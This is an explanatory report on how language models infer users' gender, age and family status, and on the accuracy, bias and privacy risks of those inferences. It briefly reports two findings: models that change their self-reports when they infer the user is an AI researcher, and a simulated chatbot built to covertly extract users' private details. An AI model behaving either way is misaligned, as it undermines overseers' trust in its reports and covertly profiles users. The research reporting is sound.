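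The tests covered Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 and 13 attributes, including gender, education and income but not age or family status. Probes trained on conversations with an inserted cue, such as a stated identity or a stereotype, had an average F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar examples, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the collected conversations and prompts. Probes trained on that collected material scored 0.70 to 0.72. A probe that works well on explicit statements such as "I am a woman" may therefore be of little use when the only clues are indirect, such as mentions of a car seat and a sore back.

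Holmov and colleagues also developed a different way to steer. They compressed each list of numbers to 128 values and passed only those to a second copy of the model, which was not given the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first. Changing the 128 values then changed Llama's answer about the targeted attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change of the same size. The low rate for random changes shows that most of the effect came from the direction of the change and not from disturbing the model.

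Answers about the 12 untargeted attributes also changed, 37% of the time on average. This is evidence against the assumption Chen and colleagues made for their dashboard, that a model represents each attribute independently. A user who corrects their gender might unknowingly change the model's guess about their income as well.

All three models also had a default user. When the researchers averaged the compressed values over many conversations and decoded the result, they got a middle-income European man, though with fairly low confidence. This default probably reflects the conversations in the collection, so a different set of users might produce a different one. Still, it suggests how a woman who gives few clues could get answers meant for a man.

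None of this shows that the guesses are correct. In their 2026 study of conversation topics, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested probes on real conversations by people who had reported their own attributes. The scores were low, though above the baselines in some later layers.

A linear probe can detect only attributes that researchers chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that describes a model's internal numbers in ordinary language. Anthropic researchers trained one copy of a model to turn a list of these numbers into a written description, and another to rebuild the numbers from that description. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the more information the description must have carried. When the researchers applied the method to three Claude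 models, the descriptions included traits of the user that the context implied, such as gender or occupation.

It also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its numbers repeatedly referred to the user as really being a Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers traced the problem to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

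Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some of these descriptions contained false claims about the text the model had processed, although the general theme was usually right. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. If a description of the runner's conversation mentioned a mother, a reviewer should treat that as a lead to check by other means, such as steering the model or rewording the message.

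Probes, steering and written descriptions all require access to the numbers inside the model. Anthropic has that access to Claude, but outside reviewers of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini generally don't and have to work from the models' answers. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested recent models this way, including Claude Sonnet 5, in *user awareness in frontier models*. They found that some models can report lower confidence about their own behaviour when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. Such a test can show that a model's guess about the user affects its answers, but not where in the model that guess is.

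## Measuring how often the guesses are right

A reviewer can test a model's guesses without seeing its internal numbers by collecting conversations from people who have reported their age and gender, asking the model for both, and counting how often it is right. Published scores vary widely. In one test, GPT-4 got sex right for 98% of Reddit users. In another, Kimi K2.6, a newer and stronger model, got gender right in 59% of conversations. Most of that difference comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

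### Setting up the test

Researchers first choose categories, and that choice can determine whether a guess counts as right. The runner, for instance, is 34. Zaman and Garimella used the brackets 18–24, 25–34, 35–44 and 45 or over, so a guess of 26 would be right and a guess of 35 would be wrong. Staab and colleagues accepted any age within five years of the true one, so 26 would be wrong and 35 would be right. Neplenbroek and colleagues used 18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over, so even a guess of 19 would be right. Wider brackets usually mean higher scores. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), a test of GPT-5 on social media profiles, attributes one of its better age results mainly to having only three age groups.

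Researchers next need the true answers, preferably from the people concerned. Zaman and Garimella took age from a survey and gender from the records of the crowdworking platform where they recruited. A cheaper way is to search old posts for people who state these facts themselves. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on profiling people from speech, describes an earlier dataset, RedDust, which labels more than 300,000 Reddit users this way. That method covers only people who mention such things in public. Researchers also have to remove the statement from the text afterwards, or the model can simply read the answer.

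Even survey answers can be slightly misleading. Zaman and Garimella collected their data in February 2026, but each chat history went back to the day the person opened the account. Someone who had just turned 25 would count as 25–34, even though they had written nearly all their messages before turning 25.

Researchers then have to decide whether to remove facts that users state outright. If "I'm 34" stays in the runner's conversation, the test measures reading rather than inference. Leaving it in makes sense for a reviewer who wants to know everything a company could learn from an account. Zaman and Garimella wanted to measure inference, so they had Llama-3.3-70B flag messages such as "As a single mother..." and deleted them. They then used the same model to guess, reasoning that it would have no advantage over the filter.

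This filter could have distorted the results in either direction. Llama checked messages one at a time but guessed from all of them together, so it may have missed some disclosures. But it also flagged about a third of all messages, and more than half of those concerned work, habits or mood, so it probably deleted many legitimate clues. The paper also leaves unclear whether names stayed in the text. Its introduction describes a step that removes them, but its methods section presents that step as part of counting disclosures and applies it only to English. If names did stay in, an email draft ending "Regards, Fatima" would give the model a strong clue to gender.

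The size of the model's lead over the majority baseline, which always names the largest group, depends on the score used. For age, Zaman and Garimella report a weighted F1 of 0.51 for the model, more than double the baseline's 0.23. In plain accuracy, the figures are 52% and 40%. F1 makes the gap look larger because always naming one group earns a zero for every other group.

The last step is to report errors for each group, because a high overall score can hide poor results for a small group. On the chats of the 212 Indian volunteers who also shared their searches, Llama reached an F1 of 0.88 for gender, compared with 0.76 for the full cohort. But 174 of the 212 were men, so always answering "man" would have been right 82% of the time. Llama was right about 89% of the time, identifying 97% of the men and 53% of the women.

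### When human readers supply the answers

The 98% score for GPT-4 comes from a 2023 study by Staab and colleagues that drew attention to the privacy risk. They showed that a general-purpose model could profile people without being trained for the task, for about a hundredth of what human readers would cost. GPT-4 matched 85.5% of their labels across eight attributes, including 97.8% of the labels for sex and 78.3% of those for age.

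The researchers wrote those labels themselves and rated their certainty about each one from 1 to 5. They scored the models only on labels rated 3 or higher, which left 279 people for sex and 120 for age. Unlike GPT-4, the researchers could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases.

The score therefore partly measures how often GPT-4 agrees with another guesser. If a woman writes about rebuilding engines, and both the human reader and GPT-4 take her for a man, the test counts GPT-4's answer as correct. To check their labels, the researchers had a second person label about a quarter of the data. When both people were reasonably certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222. That is higher than its overall score, as one would expect if human readers also disagreed on some of the cases GPT-4 appeared to get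 wrong.

A larger problem is that the readers could not label sex with enough certainty for 241 of the 520 profiles. If GPT-4 had done no better than a coin toss on those, its accuracy for sex across all 520 would have been about 76%. For age, the readers had a usable label for fewer than a quarter of the profiles.

Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on tweets whose authors' gender had been labelled by the organisers of a 2018 author-profiling competition. The test covered 1,900 people, half men and half women, with 100 tweets each. GPT-4 was right 90.2% of the time, while the best competition entry had reached 82.2% on a different sample. This is good evidence that a model can infer gender from public posts, at least for people who write a lot of them.

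GPT-4's accuracy was much lower in simulated chats. The researchers had it play a friendly chatbot that was secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and location. GPT-4 also played the users, with made-up profiles and instructions not to reveal these facts. In 224 runs, the chatbot guessed the user's sex correctly 67.9% of the time and age 49.6%.

### The synthetic dataset that followed

Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit profiles they studied, so other researchers could not reuse them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) therefore created SynthPAI, a collection of 7,823 comments by 300 invented people, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, and language models then wrote comments as these people in simulated Reddit threads, with instructions to let a person's background show without stating it. Forty volunteers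 who tried to tell the comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers knew each invented person's attributes, so they could check how reliable human readers are. The attributes a reader inferred from the comments matched the profile 83% of the time. If the same held for real Reddit users, about one human label in six would be wrong, although real people may be easier or harder to judge.

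The researchers then kept only the labels where the reader's guess matched the profile. This removed the readers' mistakes, but it also limited SynthPAI, like the Reddit data, to testing models on attributes a person could work out. GPT-4 scored 76% overall, 92.8% for sex and 69.4% for age. The researchers tested 18 models, and the stronger ones generally did better, as they had on real profiles.

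SynthPAI is useful for comparing models or privacy tools without exposing anyone, but less useful for estimating how often a chatbot is right about its users. A language model wrote the text attributed to a 50-year-old woman, so another model can identify her age and gender by relying on the same associations, even if few real women of that age write that way.

### Guessing from one conversation

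Neplenbroek and colleagues tested Kimi on PRISM, a collection of 8,011 English conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The participants had reported their own attributes. For each conversation, Kimi had to choose one option each for age, gender and five other attributes. It refused to answer for 530 conversations, mostly on controversial subjects.

Kimi scored almost nine points above the majority baseline for gender, a reliable difference, but about two points below it for age. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when a model gives one answer per person.

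Kimi applied its most common labels, male and 18–34, to too many people. It never used the label "55+", so it got the age group wrong for everyone over 55 in the test.

A model might contain more information than appears in its answers, so the researchers also trained linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used PRISM and a second collection of 26,521 conversations. With all the categories included and weighted equally, the best F1 scores were around 0.4. The researchers then made the task easier by comparing only two contrasting groups, with the same number of conversations from each. For age in PRISM, the groups were people aged 18–24 and people over 55. The best scores rose to about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for chance.

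Those figures are the highest for any attribute. The probes did best on how well people spoke English, so they did no better on age or gender. The probes that Chen, Wu and colleagues trained on role-played conversations had scored 0.94 for gender and 0.98 for age. People who are not role-playing evidently leave far fewer clues in a single conversation.

### Guessing from a whole history

Zaman and Garimella gave Llama much more information, and its overall accuracy for gender was 76%. Always answering "man" would have been right 66% of the time, because 697 of the 1,057 participants were men.

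| | 360 women | 697 men | Share of these labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "woman" | 181 | 56 | 181 of 237 = 76% |
| Labelled "man" | 165 | 623 | 623 of 788 = 79% |
| No usable answer | 14 | 18 | |
| Identified correctly | 50% | 89% | |

Llama classified 46% of the women as men and 8% of the men as women, so a woman was almost six times as likely to get the wrong label. This gap isn't visible from the reliability of the two labels, which is similar at 76% and 79%. The paper's summary gives the share of women classified as men as half, which appears to include the 14 women for whom Llama gave no usable answer.

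The label "man" was right 79% of the time largely because most of the participants were men. Suppose a service has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and Llama makes errors at the same rates. It would label about 894 of the men and 458 of the women as men, so the label would be right for 894 of 1,352 people, or 66%. If an advertiser paid to reach men, about a third of the people it reached would be women. The label "woman" would become more reliable, with 503 correct out of 583, or 86%, but about half of the women would still not receive it.

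More text did little to correct this. Llama was right about gender 73% of the time with the first 5% of each history, three points lower than with all of it. It identified 46% of the women from the first quarter of their messages and 50% from all their messages, while its accuracy for men stayed between 89% and 90%. The earlier finding that Llama typically settled on the right gender within the first 5% applies only to people whose gender it ultimately guessed correctly.

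Age was harder, and the results worsened steadily with age.

| Age | People | Identified correctly | Share of these labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 389 | 69% | 60% |
| 25–34 | 424 | 51% | 53% |
| 35–44 | 185 | 35% | 36% |
| 45 or over | 59 | 0% | 0% |

Llama identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over from their full chat histories. It had one of them right halfway through the histories but changed that answer by the end. The group is small, but zero out of 59 suggests that the true rate is unlikely to be above about 5%. The problem also occurred with data other than chats. In the Indian group, Llama identified none of the 18 people over 45 from their Google searches, YouTube searches or viewing history.

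These 59 people barely affect the main age score, because weighted F1 weights each bracket by its size. Counting all four brackets equally lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.38. The lower figure is more useful to a reviewer assessing a service with many older users.

Zaman and Garimella also compared Llama with a conventional classifier that used word counts, writing style, topics and sentiment. The classifier's F1 for gender was 0.64, well below Llama's 0.76. Its F1 for age was 0.48, close to Llama's 0.51. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on other participants' histories, while Llama was given no examples. Still, the result suggests that Llama was only slightly better than simpler software at inferring age from these histories.

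The age scores also fluctuated for no clear reason. Llama guessed age correctly 52% of the time with the first 60% of each history, 43% with the first 65%, and 53% with the first 70%. The small amount of added text is unlikely to have caused such a sharp drop and recovery, so differences of a few points between age scores may mean little.

### The reasons Llama gave

Llama had to explain each guess in two or three sentences. Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of these explanations, 200 each for age, gender and country, and found four recurring stereotypes:

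- People who wrote about technical subjects, such as Linux, networking or finance, were men.
- People with advanced technical skills lived in the West.
- People who wrote fluent English without local words were American.
- People who used modern software or informal language were young.

A second researcher checked 60 of the explanations and agreed with the coding 91.7% of the time. The errors are also consistent with the coding. Llama placed 124 participants in a specific country outside the four where participants lived, and 113 of those guesses were the United States or the United Kingdom. It put people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger age brackets. When it guessed from searches, it read skincare, bridal wear and recipes as signs of a woman, and cricket and vehicle maintenance as signs of a man. It misclassified women who searched for motorcycles or whiskey and men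 who looked up romantic Bollywood songs.

The explanations are weaker evidence of what caused the errors, because a model's stated reasons do not always match how it reached its answer. A stronger test would be to replace the questions about Linux in the same history with questions about something else and see whether the guess changes. Comparing women who write about software with women who don't would also help. If Llama guessed wrong equally often for both groups, technical topics could not explain the gap.

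A stereotype can also raise a system's accuracy, which makes it hard to remove by aiming for higher overall accuracy. Suppose 100 users ask about Linux, and 80 are men and 20 are women. A system that labels everyone a man is right 80% of the time but mislabels all 20 women. Without other clues, guessing "woman" for any user would lower its expected accuracy.

### Why the two studies differ

Zaman and Garimella report much better results than Neplenbroek and colleagues, partly because the two papers use different metrics. The gap narrows when both sets of results are expressed as accuracy and compared with their own baselines.

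| | Accuracy | Always naming the largest group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: Kimi, one conversation | 58.6% | 49.8% | +9 points |
| Gender: Llama, first 5% of history | 72.8% | 65.9% | +7 points |
| Gender: Llama, whole history | 76.1% | 65.9% | +10 points |
| Age: Kimi, one conversation | 50.5% | 52.8% | −2 points |
| Age: Llama, first 5% of history | 43.4% | 40.1% | +3 points |
| Age: Llama, whole history | 52.0% | 40.1% | +12 points |

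For gender, Kimi gained almost as much over its baseline from one conversation as Llama did from a whole history. The comparison is slightly unfair to Llama, whose higher baseline left less room for improvement. For age, both models stayed close to the baseline when they had little text, and Llama clearly beat its baseline only with a longer history. The length of the history therefore seems to matter more for age than for gender. Even 5% of a history can be a lot of text, such as 50 messages for someone with 1,000.

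The participants differed too. Zaman and Garimella's volunteers came from four countries and were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than the general population there. PRISM covers 75 countries and has different age brackets and baselines.

The topics also differed. Zaman and Garimella's volunteers shared chats they had already had for their own purposes, such as getting help with code or a health worry. PRISM's researchers asked participants to discuss their values or something controversial in about three-fifths of the conversations. Someone debating immigration may give fewer clues to their age than someone asking how to register for a university exam. Neplenbroek and colleagues acknowledge that paid participants may not use a chatbot as they would at home.

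The models also differed, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because Kimi is the stronger model and had the lower scores. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give one model both single conversations and full histories from the same people, using the same age brackets. Zaman and Garimella's results for partial histories come closest to this, although the first 5% of someone's messages may still span several conversations.

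### Newer and larger models

Larger models tend to guess better from the same text. Before choosing Llama-3.3-70B, Zaman and Garimella tried four open models on 100 guesses per attribute. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was right about gender 62% of the time and age 38%, compared with 76% and 51% for Llama-3.3-70B. With only 100 guesses each, the five-point gap between the top two models could be due to chance, but the gap between the largest and smallest is less likely to be. Always answering "man" would be right for 66% of the full cohort, which is better than the smallest model's 62% for gender.

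Few tests cover more recent models, and they measure different things. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) separately scores the facts and the inferences that GPT-5.2 Thinking produced about people from their conversations. The quality of the inferences varied by attribute, and those about family composition were among the weaker ones. For age and gender, the scores for facts and inferences tended to rise and fall together. This may be because the model based its inferences largely on what people had told it, but the correlation alone can't establish that.

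In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data*, GPT-5 was right about gender 91% of the time from a person's name alone, while two older tools scored 84% and 78%. GPT-5's score is well above the 76% that Llama reached from entire chat histories. The people and models were different, but the gap is a reason to check whether a chatbot can see the name on the account. If it can, it could be right about most users' gender even if it is quite poor at inferring gender from conversation.

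A stronger model than Llama might do better on the same histories, though Zaman and Garimella point out that it might also refuse to guess, which would lower its score. Any model can presumably infer only so much from a short conversation, since some people reveal nothing about their age or gender. That limit may partly explain why Kimi failed to beat the age baseline, but Kimi also never guessed "55+", a fault that a better model could correct.

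### Guessing when there is no evidence

All of these tests use text that might contain a clue. To find out what models do without one, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as how to improve a credit score or apply for a scholarship. They asked each model to work out the gender, race, income, education and location of the person asking, but not their age. No real person had asked the questions, so there were no correct answers to score. The researchers measured how often a model gave an answer at all:

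response rate = questions for which the model named a group ÷ all questions

Ideally, a model would not name a gender for any of the 212 questions. GPT-4.1 mini named one for 210 of them (99%), choosing "male" 157 times and "female" 53 times. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Zaman and Garimella used, named a gender for 169 and chose "male" for 105 of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro named one for 139 and chose "female" more often than "male", 82 times to 57. GPT-5 almost always declined to name one.

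The models' explanations resemble those that Zaman and Garimella found. Models associated software, cybersecurity and finance with men, and nursing, teaching and planning trips with women. One model guessed that a person asking what to know before a cruise was a woman, and gave planning ahead as its reason. Models often gave no real reason for choosing "male", or just called it statistically common, but they usually justified "female" with a job or a trait such as empathy. Nobody had written these questions about their own life, so the associations must have come from the models, not the users.

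The prompt makes these rates look worse than they might be in ordinary use. Panda and colleagues told models to look for clues and choose the best option, and listed only two options for each attribute. A model that named a gender was following instructions, and might not have inferred the user's gender otherwise. The researchers defend the design as a way to bring out hidden tendencies.

They then tried a second prompt, which told models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, though some models still guessed at education. Because the new prompt made two changes, it is unclear whether the warning or the "Unknown" option had more effect. Either way, a prompt's wording can largely determine whether a model guesses.

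Zaman and Garimella's prompt allowed only "Male" or "Female", and Neplenbroek and colleagues' prompt also had no "Unknown" option, so both studies measured how well a model guesses when it has to. A real system may be free to leave the field blank.

Even a model that declines to answer may have made an inference, as the probes of Llama-2 showed.

If a system can answer "Unknown", a reviewer needs to know how often it gives that answer for each group, as well as how often its other answers are right. Suppose it labels 60 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, and gets 63 of those 70 labels right. Its accuracy on the people it labelled is 90%, but it left 90 of the women unlabelled.

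## Handling facts about family and relationships

Facts about family can change suddenly, and they nearly always concern someone besides the user. They also come up in conversations that have little to do with the user's own life, so they are easy to attribute to the wrong person.

### How a system learns about a family

Users may state a fact about their family, reveal it while asking for help on someone's behalf, or raise a topic that only suggests it. These invented messages show the difference.

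| | Statement | Request on someone's behalf | Topic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | "I got married in June" | "Write a toast for my wife's 40th" | Ideas for an anniversary dinner |
| Children | "I have two boys" | "Explain fractions to my son" | Which car seat is safest |
| Pregnancy | "I'm 12 weeks pregnant" | "What cheese can my pregnant sister eat?" | Remedies for morning sickness |
| Divorce | "We divorced last year" | "My brother needs a letter to his ex-wife's lawyer" | How courts divide a house |
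| Bereavement | "My dad died last week" | "Help my mum word Dad's death notice" | Closing a dead person's bank account |

A person who asks for a toast may reveal a marriage, probably without thinking about it. Requests can also mislead, since a user who asks which cheeses are safe during pregnancy may be asking for a pregnant sister. A topic alone is even weaker evidence. A question about how a house is divided in a divorce could come from a husband, a law student or someone whose parents are separating.

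A user who asks, "How do I get a two-year-old to nap?" could be a parent, but could equally be a childminder, or an aunt who didn't add, "I've got my niece until Sunday." "My two-year-old" would be better evidence that the user is a parent, although a nursery teacher might write "my two-year-olds" about a class.

Some researchers try to prevent this mistake with an instruction. The prompt in *InferPriv* (2026), a test of what a model can infer from a user's outgoing message, includes the instruction to "distinguish the writer from relatives or other people". That may help with the niece, but only if the message mentions her. Models also struggle with relationships that a text implies without naming. In *SymbolicThought* (2025), they often missed in-laws, such as when they failed to infer that a son's wife is his parents' daughter-in-law.

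A wrong guess about whether someone is a parent can lead to other errors. *GraphProfiler* looks for parenthood when it estimates someone's age, and its prompt also allows parenthood as evidence of relationship status. A profiler that mistook an aunt for a mother could therefore infer that she has a partner and misjudge her age.

### How often the guesses are right

The published scores for relationship status range from 58% to 94%, mainly because the tests differ in which people they count.

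Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched their own labels for relationship status 91.5% of the time. Most of these cases were easy. The researchers rated the difficulty of each label from 1 to 5, and gave 150 of the 168 relationship labels a 1 or a 2. They scored GPT-4 only on the 165 labels they were sure enough of, which left out about two-thirds of the 520 Reddit profiles. Human readers sometimes disagreed over whether a person was divorced or single.

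GPT-4's score fell 12.3 points to 79.2% on the invented people in SynthPAI, the largest drop for any of the eight attributes. Yukhymenko and colleagues point out that real people sometimes state personal facts outright, which the invented people avoid doing. Some of GPT-4's success on Reddit may therefore have come from reading facts that people had stated.

Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 single conversations with real people and had it infer each person's marital status from four options: never been married, married, divorced or widowed. It was right 58.3% of the time, which is better than the 25% expected from random guessing but slightly below the 59.3% it would have scored by always answering "never been married". It chose that answer too often. Someone who had lived with a partner for ten years without marrying would count as "never been married", so even a correct answer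 could miss the most important relationship in that person's life. Few widowed people took part, so the score is a poor guide to how well Kimi identifies them.

In the same conversations, married people discussed managing relationships less often than other people did, so a system that took relationship advice as a sign of marriage would reverse the actual correlation in this group. *GraphProfiler*'s prompt sensibly excludes general advice about romance as evidence.

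The best scores come from simulated conversations about mental health. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude play each person, with instructions to treat personal information as private and not volunteer it. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profiles. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 infer each person's attributes from the finished conversation.

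| Test | Attribute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neplenbroek and colleagues, one real conversation | Marital status | 58.3% right, against a baseline of 59.3% |
| Staab and colleagues, real Reddit profiles | Relationship status | 91.5% agreement with human readers |
| Yukhymenko and colleagues, invented Reddit profiles | Relationship status | 79.2% right |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated chats | Marital status | 93.5% right in the 107 chats with a guess |
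| Wang and colleagues, simulated chats | Parental status | 93.2% right in the 117 chats with a guess |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated chats | Pregnancy | No guesses |

GPT-5.4 could leave an attribute blank, and did so for parental status in more than half of the chats. Across all 240, including the blanks, it correctly identified parental status in 45% and marital status in 42%. Kimi could not leave marital status blank, which explains at least part of the gap between 58% and 94%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 117 were parents. If nearly all were, always answering "parent" would have scored almost as well.

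GPT-5.4 guessed whether the client was pregnant in 28.3% of transcripts of real counselling sessions, but in none of the simulated chats. Some of those guesses may have been "not pregnant", perhaps because the client was a man, and the transcripts came without the true answers, so the figure doesn't show how many clients were pregnant. The comparison still suggests that the simulated chats lacked many of the incidental remarks that reveal a family situation.

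Real chatbot histories would provide better evidence, but Zaman and Garimella did not try to infer family status from the ones they studied. The closest result for children is from *Evaluating Personal Information Output*, where inferences about family composition were among the weaker ones. No accuracy figure seems to exist for detecting pregnancy, recent separation or the death of a relative in real chatbot histories. A company that says its system can detect these should have to show its own test results.

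### Target and the pregnant teenager

The best-known claim that a company can detect a pregnancy is older than chatbots. In the New York Times article *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, Duhigg (2012) described how marketing staff at the US retailer Target asked Andrew Pole, a newly hired statistician, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant, even if she didn't want Target to know.

Target gave each customer an ID and linked it to details such as age, marital status and whether they had children. According to Vice's *Target Knows You're Pregnant*, Pole combined these records with purchases of 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain vitamins, to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score. About a year later, the story goes, a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis, angry that the company had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby products. He later apologised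 after learning that she was due in August.

Forbes retold this under a headline saying Target had figured out the pregnancy before the girl's father did, and the story spread widely. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, points out that Forbes was only summarising Duhigg's article, which drew on a 2010 conference talk by Pole. Piatetsky treats the story as an example of how unsupported assumptions become accepted. A Medium post archived by the AI Incident Database, *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did* (2020), rejects the claim outright. Details have also changed in the retelling. The database's own entry, *Target pregnancy prediction algorithm*, uses the word "allegedly" and places the family in Atlanta.

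Even if every detail of the Target story is true, one correct guess is almost no evidence of a model's accuracy. Suppose a retailer scores 10,000 women, of whom 200 are pregnant. Its model flags 160 of them, along with 490 (5%) of the other 9,800. Only about 25% of the 650 flagged women are pregnant. Any of the 160 correct guesses could lead to a story like Target's, while most of the 490 women flagged by mistake would probably throw the coupons away. The daughter in the Target story might also have received the coupons for a reason unrelated to her score.

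There is less doubt that Target tried to predict pregnancy and that its staff expected customers to mind. Pole said some people would be uncomfortable if Target congratulated a woman on her first child when she had never told the company she was pregnant.

### Facts that go out of date

A family fact that a system records correctly can be wrong a year later. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), which proposes a way to manage chatbot memory, lists several ways this happens. A new fact can replace an old one, as when someone remarries. An event such as a due date can pass. A user can take back a statement, perhaps after calling off an engagement, and two conversations can contradict each other.

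As an illustration with invented rates, suppose 95% of the "married" records in a system are right when it makes them, and 2% of marriages end each year through divorce or death. If nobody updates the records, the share still right after t years is:

0.95 × 0.98ᵗ

After five years, the share of "married" records that are still correct is 0.95 × 0.904, or about 86%, and after ten years it is about 78%. The calculation ignores remarriage and assumes that people wrongly recorded as married stay unmarried. The decline is slow, but all the new errors concern people who have recently divorced or lost a spouse. A bank's chatbot that relied on such a record might also be using a characteristic that discrimination law protects.

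Some family facts go out of date quickly. Every record of a current pregnancy is wrong within about nine months, and "has a toddler" stays true for perhaps two years. A child's date of birth stays accurate, but it is more identifying.

People seldom tell a chatbot to correct its records. Someone who once mentioned a husband may later ask about one-bedroom flats and how to furnish a room for the children's weekends, which suggests a separation without stating it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect such indirect signs of change. It used 400 scenarios in which a later remark implied that an earlier fact no longer held, with both remarks buried in long chat histories. The scenarios covered everyday life in general, so the results are only a guide to how models handle family facts.

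Each scenario came with three questions. One asked directly whether the old fact was still true, another assumed it was, and the third was an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 55.2%.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's score | New remark concerns the same fact | New remark concerns a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 92% | 69% |
| Question assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
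| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

Ordinary requests are probably the best guide, since a divorced user is unlikely to ask a question that assumes they are still married. The remark about a one-bedroom flat belongs in the right-hand column because it is about housing and only indirectly about the marriage. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should test them with ordinary requests as well as direct questions, because a model that correctly answers "Is this user still married?" may still suggest a holiday for two.

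Separate memory software did not solve the problem. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems, and examined the best of them, LightMem, running on the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. When new information arrived, LightMem usually found the old note that it contradicted, but marked only 3.3% of the notes it found as needing an update, so the rest stayed in memory alongside the new information. Their own prototype checks whether an old note still holds as soon as new information arrives, and can mark the current state as unknown. The prototype raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, but it handled fewer than half of the ordinary requests correctly.

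Some memory tests would miss this failure. According to *Fortunate Recall*, the grader for one widely used test accepts an answer with the outdated fact as long as it also includes the new one. An assistant that mentioned both a user's marriage and their divorce could pass.

### People who never used the chatbot

A user who writes about a divorce also describes a former spouse, who may never have used the chatbot. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise the problem, gives the example of a social media app that collects information about a user's friends when the user installs it. It also cites a real conversation in which a journalist pasted WhatsApp messages containing other people's information into a chatbot to get help with an article.

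Users may not check text for private information before pasting it into a chatbot. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of memory in commercial AI agents, includes documents and emails among the ways personal information can enter memory without the user intending it. Someone who wants a politer reply to a custody email might paste in the whole thread, including the former partner's new address and the name of the children's school.

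In Garimella's count of saved ChatGPT notes, 27% of users had at least one that identified someone else, which suggests that such notes are common. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of disclosures in real chatbot conversations, found that users often ask for stories full of names and ages. It is very difficult to tell whether a character in these stories is invented or is someone the user knows.

Privacy tests can leave out the people a user mentions. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), which tests privacy in chatbot memory, requires every private fact in its tasks to refer to the user, "not to another person". This makes the test simpler, but a system could do well on it and still keep everything a user has written about a relative or partner.

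Sam can't correct the information in the runner's account. If Sam also uses a chatbot, the two accounts might conflict, with one recording a marriage and the other a separation. The runner's child is in an even weaker position, because a parent's account could hold years of information about the child's illnesses and school troubles before the child is old enough to object.

### Harms particular to family information

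If a user has a miscarriage, a chatbot that still has the due date stored might suggest a pram. If its memory updates automatically, it might even ask how the baby is. The user would then have to explain the loss to stop the suggestions.

Most research on painful reminders involves people who use chatbots for company or emotional support, not bereaved people specifically. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, participants objected when a companion brought up experiences they considered resolved. One wanted to be able to mark information as outdated, and another wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a participant who had vented about something painful didn't want it to come up in the next conversation. Another suggested blocking memories temporarily, which might suit a widow who wants the chatbot to remember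 her husband but not to mention him when she asks for a recipe.

On a shared account, other people can see correct facts that a user wanted to keep private. If a teenager asks about pregnancy tests on the family's tablet, a later answer or advert could reveal it to a parent, much as the coupons supposedly did in the Target story. *Your Home Remembers* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that records household conversations and answers questions about them, acknowledges that a version for real homes would need separate permissions for each resident and a way to recognise who is speaking, so that one resident couldn't access another's sensitive information.

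Giving relatives separate accounts leaves open what they should be able to learn about each other. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) proposes that household agents keep separate memories and ask a family member, especially a teenager, before sharing anything with another agent. It also proposes changing how long agents keep information as family relationships change. This would matter when a couple separates, because permissions they set up while living together could let one partner keep following the other's life.

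A chatbot's memory can be dangerous for a user in an abusive relationship. A controlling partner who knows the user's passcode could open the chatbot and ask what it has stored about the user. The answer might mention a search for a flat, a question about custody or a pregnancy the user has kept quiet. Deleting the memory may leave the original chats in place, and deleting everything may make the partner suspicious.

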